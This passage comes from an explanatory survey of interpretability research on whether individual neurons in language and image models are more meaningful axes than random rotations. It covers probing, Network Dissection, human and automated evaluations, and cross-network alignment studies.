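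"Sentiment" was also too broad a label, because the cells' values at the end of a review seem to follow the sentiment of the most recent text. This matches Radford and colleagues' description of the cell as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford Sentiment Treebank test example, the accuracy of the classifier on all cells fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging each cell's values over the whole review largely removed the problem.

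The label has some independent support from a second training run. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the model again, the new network also had a strongly predictive cell, though with its sign reversed.

In a transformer, sentiment looks more like a direction to which individual neurons contribute. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) compares a sentiment direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with each MLP neuron's output direction. A few neurons align with the sentiment direction far more closely than the others. One responds to "not hesitate", another to negative words after a contraction of "not", and another to "however" after something negative. The paper calls these examples anecdotal, but they illustrate how an MLP neuron could correlate with sentiment ratings while representing something much narrower.

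### Different patterns in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 residual-stream coordinates at the marker that BERT places before the input.

The top examples for coordinate 221 suggested a clear label in each collection of text, but none of the labels fit the other collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that opened with a date, such as one announcing a plan for a new football stadium. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

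Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how often this happens. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, the patterns covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions. A pattern in the top examples was therefore no evidence that a coordinate was special, because a random direction was about as likely to have one. With only 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

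Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, so the furthest neighbourhood along a given direction depends on the collection. Annotators added to the problem by sometimes finding patterns where there were none.

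Some meanings did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each coordinate's range into fifths and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. The trend was steady in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. Correlations over the whole range can therefore reveal a consistent relationship that the top examples obscure.

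The illusion also affects MLP neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the first layers of a language model with 70 million parameters. In a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe". But the neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

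A label may be less likely to mislead when it describes a neuron's effect on the output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that predict a particular next token, because their effect should be the same in any kind of text. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text. Two parts is few, though, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron whose highest activations all came from one kind of text could still mislead.

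### What a ranking of neurons measures

Probes can rank all the neurons in a layer by their importance for a property. The usual test of a ranking is to give the same probe only the top *k* neurons and measure its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that this accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe.

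To separate them, they tried each ranking with more than one probe. The neurons were the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's word representations, and the tests covered 156 combinations drawn from 13 grammatical attributes, nine languages and three layers. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe. Another came from a probe that models activations as Gaussian, and was built by adding the most useful neuron at each step. The third, called Probeless, used no probe and sorted neurons by how much their average values differed between labels. They also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking.

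In almost half of the combinations, the best-first order beat the random one and the random one beat the worst-first, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or worst-first neurons than the linear probe did with its own best-first neurons, and sometimes the opposite happened. The Gaussian probe was also more prone to memorising which label went with which word, which can raise its accuracy even if the neurons contain no general grammatical information.

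For small groups of neurons, the linear probe did better using neurons picked by the Gaussian ranking than using those picked by its own ranking. This is another reason not to label a neuron by its probe weight.

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a probe can find information the model never uses. They tested this by changing the top-ranked neurons and checking whether the model predicted the same word in a different grammatical form. Setting neurons to zero had very little effect. In the second layer, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without raising the error rate. Shifting neurons towards their average values for another label had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in that layer, shifting 50 neurons chosen by Probeless made 49% of predictions wrong, compared with 1% when the same neurons were zeroed. In 37% of all cases, the shift made the model produce the right word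 with the wrong gender.

The Gaussian ranking was best for probing small groups of neurons, but Probeless was better for changing the output. On Spanish gender, the Gaussian ranking needed 80 neurons to reach 25%, while Probeless reached 37% with 50. The comparison somewhat favours Probeless, because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its label averages, and Probeless picks the neurons for which that difference is largest. The conclusion that encoded and used information can differ doesn't depend on which ranking performs better. A random ranking is a weaker control than a random rotation, because it compares neurons only with other neurons, not with other axes.

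### Sparse probing

A *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k* neurons. The probe should do well at *k* = 1 if one neuron is enough to detect a property, but should need a larger *k* if the property lies along a direction spread over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used these probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no properties, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word, and facts about people such as their occupation.

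Choosing the neurons is the difficult part, because a layer with 4,096 neurons has more than 8 million possible pairs and 11 billion possible triples. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. For small *k*, an optimisation algorithm then finds the group among them that provably fits best, which addresses much of the concern about ranking neurons poorly. For larger *k*, they fit a probe to many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, refit the probe and repeat until only *k* remain. Finally, they train a new logistic regression on the selected neurons.

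They score this probe on held-out examples with F1, which combines precision (the share of the examples it flags that have the property) and recall (the share of the examples with the property that it flags).

Selecting neurons by their average activation can discard those that help only in combination with others, such as the neuron for review length. Sparse probing can therefore underestimate how much a small group of neurons reveals about a property.

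Gurnee and colleagues measured how concentrated each property is by lowering *k* from 256 to 1. The table shows what to expect for three hypothetical layers with white activations, where each added neuron contributes its own share of the variance explained. In each layer, a probe that can use every neuron predicts the property perfectly.

| How the neurons share the property | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 |
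|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron has 90%, and 100 others share the rest | 90% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| One neuron has 36%, and 64 others share the rest | 36% | 45% | 85% | 100% |
| 100 neurons have equal shares | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

In the middle row, one neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with the property. The slow rise after *k* = 1 shows that many other neurons add new information, as expected if the property lies along a distributed direction. In real layers, neurons often carry overlapping information, so a curve can level off early even when many neurons carry the property.

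*BARTSmiles* (2022) fits L1-penalised probes to the last layer of a molecule model, using a drug dataset called Clintox. On one of the labels, a probe using a single neuron scores 0.77 and one using seven neurons scores 0.987. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best single neuron is therefore useful, but far from the best available readout. These figures come from the validation data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

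Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern for two-word phrases such as "social security". They identified three neurons in one layer that respond much more strongly to this phrase than to either word in other combinations. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But these unrelated phrases differ between neurons, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

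A probe's performance may also rise slowly as neurons are added because the researcher's property combines several features that each have their own neuron, rather than because one feature is spread over many neurons. For example, a probe for athletes could need several neurons because the model has separate ones for different sports. Only one of them should be active for a given athlete, so a researcher can check which neurons are active together. That check doesn't work for a property such as "living female soccer player". The model could represent it with one neuron for each part of the description, and all three would be active together even though the model had no single feature for the combination.

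Larger models can make the curves even harder to interpret. As the models grew, the representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in a few neurons, while those of parts of speech changed little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some properties may also split into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for capitals would need more neurons.

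### Why a high score at *k* = 1 is not enough

A single-neuron probe with a high score can be misleading if its negative examples are too easy. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished a two-word phrase almost perfectly from phrases that shared one of its words. When they recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. The scores were correct for the original dataset, which didn't include those phrases.

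Rare properties cause a related problem. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, and its activations on titles looked well separated from those on other text. But titles are so rare that even a small fraction of the other tokens can outnumber them. Fewer than half of the neuron's activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, so "titles and headings" would have been a better label.

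Precision and recall can suggest how to correct a label. High recall with low precision means the neuron responds to the property but also to other things, so it may represent something broader or be polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower. In the largest Pythia model, a neuron that responded to all passive verbs was also active on nearby prepositions. Another neuron with high precision for verbs did not respond to passive ones.

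A neuron's high score also doesn't show that it is the only neuron that predicts the property. For two-word phrases, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the top 50 in a layer all had high F1 scores. Variance concentrated in a few dimensions can have the same effect, as the earlier chance calculation showed.

### Labels that hold up, and recent claims

Some labels have passed demanding tests. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that track the kind of text in the input, such as French or a particular programming language. They found candidates by averaging activations over whole passages, then checked every token, since a neuron with a high average on French text might respond only to French nouns. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word.

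They also set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the smallest model, zeroing a single French neuron increased the prediction error on French by an average of 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest, zeroing one neuron increased the error on French by only 0.2%. The smaller effect is less surprising given that the largest model has about 524,000 MLP neurons and the smallest has about 12,000.

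The labels still had exceptions. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many code neurons did not activate on comments in code. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to prove that any of these neurons responds to only one feature, because that would require ruling out responses to very rare inputs. Still, a label that predicts a neuron's activations on new text and its effect on the model's predictions is useful, even if a nearby direction would do slightly better. The sentiment cell is useful in the same way, since adding the other 4,095 cells raised accuracy on IMDB by only 0.58 percentage points.

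More recent studies still assign linguistic functions to individual units. De Varda and colleagues cite Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025), who identified units specialised in syntax and tested them by disabling them, and Han and colleagues (2026), who identified units specialised in morphology and syntax. If disabling a group of units damages one ability and spares others, the model probably relies on those units for that ability. But this does not show that the neuron axes are the best way to describe the ability. To show that, a study would also have to select and disable an equal number of rotated axes, or remove the direction that a probe finds, and check whether the damage was less specific.

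De Varda and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether the axes of language models are arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues had made a limited comparison, on two-word phrases, between neurons and random mixtures of neurons, which they created by multiplying the MLP activations by random matrices. The same single-neuron probes predicted the phrases better from the original neurons than from the mixtures, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the classification task as easy and call for more careful experiments.

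## Comparing a network's neuron axes with randomly rotated axes

Rotating a layer's axes changes what each axis measures but loses no information. If **h** is the list of activations and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, the rotated activations are **r** = Q**h**, and the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, recovers **h** exactly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a second network that takes the rotated activations and computes *g*(Qᵀ**r**), where *g* stands for all the layers after **h**. Its output equals the original network's output, *g*(**h**), on every input.

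The original and rotated networks make the same predictions, so if a researcher can interpret 100 axes before the rotation and only 20 after it, the drop must come from the choice of axes. If the number stays at 100, the neurons are no easier to interpret than arbitrary axes.

The result depends on how the researcher judges whether an axis is interpretable. Two well-known experiments on image classifiers used different measures and reached opposite conclusions.

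### Judging axes by their top images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in activation space. They found the held-out images that most activated each unit, and those whose activations had the largest projection onto each random direction. They did this for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

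The MNIST digits that most activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those with the highest values along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs also seemed to form meaningful groups for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the activation space as a whole.

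They judged the images by eye and reported no counts or independent raters, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of axis are equally good. Someone looking at ten similar digits can nearly always find a stroke they share. The better-controlled BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues also found no clear difference, but it tested residual-stream coordinates, where there is less reason to expect special axes.

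Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledge that looking at top images doesn't explain a network's behaviour on other inputs.

### Counting the concepts that axes match

Bau and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, which covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations that researchers can compare with those pixels. The method, also called Network Dissection, has five steps:

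1. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled, adding up over images. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. If the unit's best IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.
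5. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. Bau and colleagues call these unique detectors.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, because if the marked and labelled areas are the same size, only about 8% of each needs to overlap the other. But a much higher threshold would exclude good detectors of large things. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

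Human raters also checked the automatic labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, conv5, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. Conv5 was therefore the most suitable layer for a rotation test.

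Conv5 has 256 units. Bau and colleagues drew a rotation uniformly at random from all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, applied it to the activations, and counted the unique detectors again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues' results suggested, the rotation should have replaced some concepts with others and left the total about the same.

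They also tried partial rotations. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of 128 turns, each in its own plane and through its own angle. The matrix Q^α multiplies all the angles by α, so α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased.

These partial rotations are relevant to a neuron with a correlation of 0.6. For a typical random rotation of this size, an axis at α = 0.5 has a cosine of about 0.64 with the neuron it started from, an angle of about 50 degrees. At α = 0.25 the cosine is still about 0.9. In this layer, partial random rotations therefore produced axes that correlate well with the original neurons but match fewer concepts overall than the neurons do.

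The 80% figure is based on a count of distinct concepts, which could fall because fewer axes match any concept or because more of them match the same few. The count also misses axes that respond to something coherent that Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues rotated the raw activations, so a few units with very large variance could have affected every rotated axis. The test also doesn't show that training caused the alignment, because a ReLU can make a layer's axes unusual even in an untrained layer. Repeating the rotation on an untrained network would help separate the effect of training from that of the ReLU.

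### How the two measures can disagree

The images that most strongly activate an axis can be coherent even when the axis mixes several features. Suppose the activation along a rotated axis is 0.8 times the strength of feature A plus 0.6 times the strength of feature B. Each feature is present in 1% of a million images, the two never occur together, and their strengths follow the same exponential distribution, in which very strong examples are rare.

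| Images examined | Share showing A | Share showing B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 91% | 9% |
| Top 5,000 (0.5%) | 60% | 40% |

A person looking at the top ten images would see about nine examples of feature A and would probably name the axis after it. Feature A dominates there because its larger weight matters most for the strongest readings. Over the top 0.5%, the range Network Dissection uses, two-fifths of the images show something other than A.

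Network Dissection is also stricter because it requires the axis to respond at the right place in the image and to match a concept labelled in advance. Photographs can look alike because they share a background or a colour scheme, even if the axis doesn't pick out any one thing in them.

Szegedy and colleagues may have been right that random directions have meaningful top images but wrong to conclude that the neuron basis is arbitrary. Random directions do well when judged by their top images because that test is easy to pass. The rotation of conv5 is better evidence about the axes themselves, at least for concepts that people have labelled.

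### Neurons against chosen directions

A random direction is a weak baseline because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature direction. In the earlier example of a white layer with 4,096 neurons, the best neuron easily beat the rotated axes even though it was 53 degrees from the sentiment direction.

*Network Dissection* shows that neurons are better axes than random ones, but not that they are the best axes. To find out whether another direction is better, researchers would need to choose directions deliberately and score them the same way as the neurons.

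*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses Network Dissection's statistics to compare neuron axes with randomly rotated axes in a 2,048-neuron layer of the image classifier Inception-v3. It gives two totals for each set of axes, which appear to be the number of axes that match a concept and the number of distinct concepts they match.

| Set of 2,048 axes | Matching axes | Distinct concepts |
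|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 833 | 138 |
| Principal components | 287 | 50 |
| Learned directions, best version | 987 | 256 |

A full set of principal components is a rotation of the neuron axes, though not a random one. It matched 64% fewer concepts than the neurons did, which is similar to the result for conv5. The learned directions matched 86% more concepts than the neurons.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite result for principal components. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, principal components did better than neurons on two measures of completeness (how fully an explanation reflects what the network does) and on interpretability, which the study tested with users. Whether principal components beat neurons seems to depend on the network and the measures, both of which were different in this study. It may also depend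 on the number of components, since the first few capture as much variance as possible, while a count over all 2,048 includes many that capture very little.

### Similarity among the top images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better directions without using concept labels. They scored each direction **u** with an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of its top five images:

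II(**u**) = average of sim(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) over the top five images.

Klindt and colleagues' main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares two images by their activations in a trained network. They tested it against human judgement using data from an earlier experiment, in which people saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then picked which of two new images would also activate it. LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so they focused on an early layer with 256 neurons in ResNet50, another image classifier.

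Klindt and colleagues found directions with K-means, which sorts activations into groups, and used the centre of each group as a direction. With 256 groups, these directions scored higher than the 256 neurons and higher than directions from PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder's directions also scored higher than the neurons. When Klindt and colleagues split the neurons at the median score and ran K-means on each half separately, the new directions scored higher than the neurons in both halves, so the advantage wasn't limited to low-scoring neurons.

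However, the index may favour K-means, because K-means groups images with similar activations and the index is higher for directions whose top images are similar. The study also did not test random directions, which had done well on top images in the earlier experiments, so its results do not show how the neurons or the K-means directions compare with chance.

In another test, they took every pair of neurons in the layer, scaled the two activations to equal variance, added them, and compared the interpretability index of the sum with that of the better neuron. The sum gives one of the axes that rotating the pair by 45 degrees would produce. Most sums were less interpretable than the better neuron, but a good fraction were more interpretable. The neurons that were already easy to interpret gained the least.

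With 256 neurons there are 32,640 pairs, so some of the best sums probably scored well by chance. Still, the pattern makes sense if some neurons lie along features and others lie between them, because rotation makes the first kind worse but can improve the second if it is the right rotation.

Klindt and colleagues also ran their analysis on an untrained network, and the K-means directions already beat the neurons there. A direction can therefore beat the neurons on this index without being something the network learned, because images that look alike can produce similar activations even when the weights are random. Simple properties such as colour predicted the directions' responses well before training, but image categories predicted them better after training.

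### Asking people

In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison on 560 people in three online experiments. They assigned each participant either to single neurons or to directions spread over many neurons. In each trial, nine images on the right activated the neuron or direction strongly, and nine on the left activated it weakly. The participant chose which of two further images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

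The experiments used 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and broke down their activations with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds them as sums of a few directions, with no negative amounts. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most images as a candidate for the clearest pattern behind the neuron's activity.

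The analysis covered the 138, 133 and 122 participants who passed the practice and attention checks in the three experiments. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly more often with directions than with neurons. But they could answer some trials without working out which visual feature mattered, for example when all the images on the right showed monkeys and none on the left did. The second experiment used weakly activating images whose categories matched those of the images on the right as closely as possible. Participants again did better with directions, and their accuracy with neurons in the deepest group of layers was much lower than in the first experiment. A third experiment, which combined natural images with synthetic ones generated to activate the neuron or direction strongly, gave the same overall result.

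The advantage of directions over neurons was statistically significant in all three experiments and was larger in deeper layers. The overall gap was larger in the second experiment than in the first, but not significantly. Zeroing a direction's activation also generally reduced the network's output score more than zeroing a neuron's did, which suggests that the network relied more on the directions.

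These results support looking beyond neurons, but the neurons and directions were chosen differently. The neurons were a broad sample, while a search picked each direction because it was prominent among a neuron's own top images. Participants saw no random directions, so the experiments can't show whether neurons are easier to understand than arbitrary axes. Colin and colleagues also caution that grouping images correctly is only a rough measure of understanding a feature.

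### Automated scores and language models

Testing thousands of axes on people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. One model writes an explanation of what activates a neuron or direction, and another uses the explanation to predict the activations on new text. Researchers could repeat the rotation test on a large scale by scoring neurons and rotated axes this way. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that sparse-autoencoder features score about four times as high as neurons on its interpretability measure, but it compares neurons with chosen directions, not random ones.

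*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. In stored tests of 500 sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature had the strongest activation at the centre. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the central token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passages where "yes" is right and the accuracy on those where "no" is right, so chance is 0.5. A judge that relied on the position of the marks could give neurons and rotated axes similar scores even if one set was much more meaningful.

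High interpretability scores can also occur without any learned features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models and of versions with randomised weights. Explanations of the autoencoders' latents scored similarly for both. Shi and colleagues cite a related finding by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several measures. A rotation test that relied on these scores would need an untrained network as a second control.

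The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of axes. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures for sparse autoencoders trained on image models didn't correlate with one another or with an automated explanation score, which they had checked in a user study. One basis could therefore beat another on one measure and lose to it on another, as happened with principal components in Inception-v3 and AlexNet.

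The evidence that neurons are better than arbitrary axes is strongest for convolutional image classifiers, where it comes mainly from matches with labelled concepts. Several methods have also found directions in these networks that do better than the neurons. There is less evidence for language models. MLP neurons did better than random mixtures on Gurnee and colleagues' easy task. For residual-stream coordinates, the BERT experiment found no advantage, while de Varda and colleagues found a modest one by comparing separately trained networks, which needs neither concept labels nor a judge.

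## Matching neurons across separately trained networks

When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the review model a second time, the new network also had a cell that predicted sentiment well. They needed sentiment labels to find it. A researcher can instead run both networks on the same reviews and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, without deciding in advance what any neuron means.

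A close match can be evidence that a layer's axes aren't arbitrary, because the two networks start from different random weights. If the axes were arbitrary, they would differ between training runs, and neurons in one network would match neurons in the other no better than rotated axes would. If neurons do match better, something common to both runs must favour those axes, such as the architecture, the data or the training method. This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone defines sentiment or judges coherence, but it also doesn't show what a neuron means.

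A high correlation between neurons in two networks doesn't by itself show that the networks share the same axes. Suppose network A is the two-neuron layer from the earlier table of reviews, and network B has one neuron for sentiment and one for formality. Ignoring signs, each neuron in A correlates at 0.8 with one neuron in B. But with only two neurons, randomly rotated axes would average 0.90, and the right rotation would give 1. To interpret a matching score, a researcher needs to know the average score for random rotations and, ideally, the score for the best one.

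### One-to-one matches and matches between groups

A network's neurons come in no meaningful order, so neuron 37 in one network has no special connection with neuron 37 in another. Researchers have to search for matching neurons, and the result depends partly on the matching rule. In a semi-matching, each neuron is paired with its most correlated partner in the other network, and several neurons may share a partner. In a one-to-one matching, no neurons share a partner, and the pairs are chosen to maximize total correlation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule, keeping a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

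*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared separately trained convolutional networks by pairing neurons one to one and by using spectral clustering, which can match a group of neurons in one network with a group in the other. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), the study found that the networks shared small subspaces but not the axes within them. For example, three neurons in one network might span the same three-dimensional space as three neurons in the other, but along different axes. Both networks would then contain every feature in that space, even though there might be no close match between individual neurons.

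In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues later looked for MLP neurons that recur across five separately trained GPT-2 models. Only 1–5% of the neurons met their threshold for universality, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* reports. This count doesn't show whether the other neurons have weaker partners that fell below the threshold, contribute to shared features that each network spreads over several neurons, or represent things that only one of the networks learned.

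### Rotating gradually away from the original axes

Khosla and Williams contrast two hypotheses. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks with different initial weights arrive at similar neurons. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they arrive at similar subspaces with the axes turned at random. To distinguish the two, Khosla and Williams rotate one network's axes a little at a time and see whether its match with the other network gets worse. In the form that de Varda and colleagues use, the test has five steps:

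1. Run both networks on the same stimuli, and set some of the stimuli aside.
2. On the training stimuli, match each unit in the target network to the source unit with which it correlates most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. On the held-out stimuli, measure the correlation between the matched units, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative. The average over all target units is the alignment score.
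4. Rotate the source network's activations by Q^α, the partial rotation that Bau and colleagues used, and repeat the matching and scoring for values of α from 0 (the original axes) to 1 (a fully random rotation).
5. Repeat with new random rotations and average the results.

Held-out stimuli matter because, with 376 training sentences, the best of 768 unrelated neurons would typically correlate with a target unit at about 0.17 by chance. The rotated axes are matched to new partners at every value of α, so they go through the same selection as the original axes.

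If the score falls as α rises, the original axes are better than arbitrary ones, but they may still be far from the best. To estimate the highest possible score, De Varda and colleagues start from the original axes, use gradient descent to search for the rotation that scores highest, and test it on held-out stimuli. They call axes fully canonical if no rotation does better. The search could miss the best rotation, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher than their estimate.

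Khosla and Williams instead use soft matching, which gives every unit an equal share of weight to distribute among possible partners and lets each partner accept only its own equal share. This prevents a wide layer from scoring well just because it has more candidates. In the earlier example, soft matching lowers the three-neuron network's score against the six-neuron one from perfect to 0.5, because half of the larger network has no counterpart.

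They applied the test to convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs. Two ResNet20 networks trained from different initial weights matched best on their original axes, and the match worsened steadily as the axes were rotated, in both early and late layers. They found the same pattern between ResNet20 and a different architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on different image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The shared axes therefore can't be a peculiarity of one architecture or one set of images, although all the networks classify images and the two collections are similar.

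Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; an article with the same title followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They found consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the artificial networks covered both hearing and vision, and the original axes came much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models.

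The human visual system has regions that respond selectively to faces, places and food. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider whether axes selective for these categories reflect the categories' biological importance. But Khosla and colleagues point out that similar axes arise in artificial networks, for which faces and food have no such importance. They also report practical advantages of the original axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

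Matching single units can also reveal differences that more flexible comparisons miss. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from people viewing photographs. Fitting a linear map from each classifier to the brain gave nearly the same scores across classifier types and visual pathways. With soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway associated with recognising objects. A linear map can combine units freely, so it can't show whether the individual units resemble one another.

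Recurring units also tend to be easier to interpret. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gave each neuron an automated interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Across four image models, the two measures were positively related in all twelve comparisons (each model's neurons against each of the other three models). The relationship was weaker in three language models tested on 100,000 common words. The relationship may partly reflect a shared cause, since a neuron that responds strongly to something simple could be both easy to describe and easy to match.

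### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual streams of twelve language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which are not transformers. They ran 627 English sentences through each model and averaged its activations over the tokens in each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and had inflated the results.

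They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other eleven models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the alignment score was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive in every pair. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest score on their original axes, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. Two models therefore don't need the same architecture to align better on their original axes.

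People had seen the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, so the researchers also matched each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) in the language-processing regions to a single axis in the model. Random rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and all twelve models scored lower after rotation in both. The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Although the researchers selected the most reliable voxels, those voxels' responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 and 0.13 on average.

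When the analysis included all the language voxels, the researchers also reported scores for the best rotation. In the first experiment, random rotations scored 0.037, the original axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057. In the second, the scores were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the original axes scored about a third of the way from random rotations to the best rotation. For matches with other models and with linguistic features, de Varda and colleagues describe the remaining gap as large.

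The linguistic features test whether the axes match properties people can name. Three sets consist of pairs in which one item is well formed and the other is not. One set covers the inflection of invented words, another twelve areas of syntax, and the third category membership, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". The remaining two sets contain people's ratings of 13,372 words. Perceptual ratings measure how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each of six senses, while affective ratings measure how pleasant, arousing and controllable it feels. The table's last column gives the score of one rotation fitted to all the features together.

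| Feature set | Original axes minus random axes | Models in which the original axes did better | Best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
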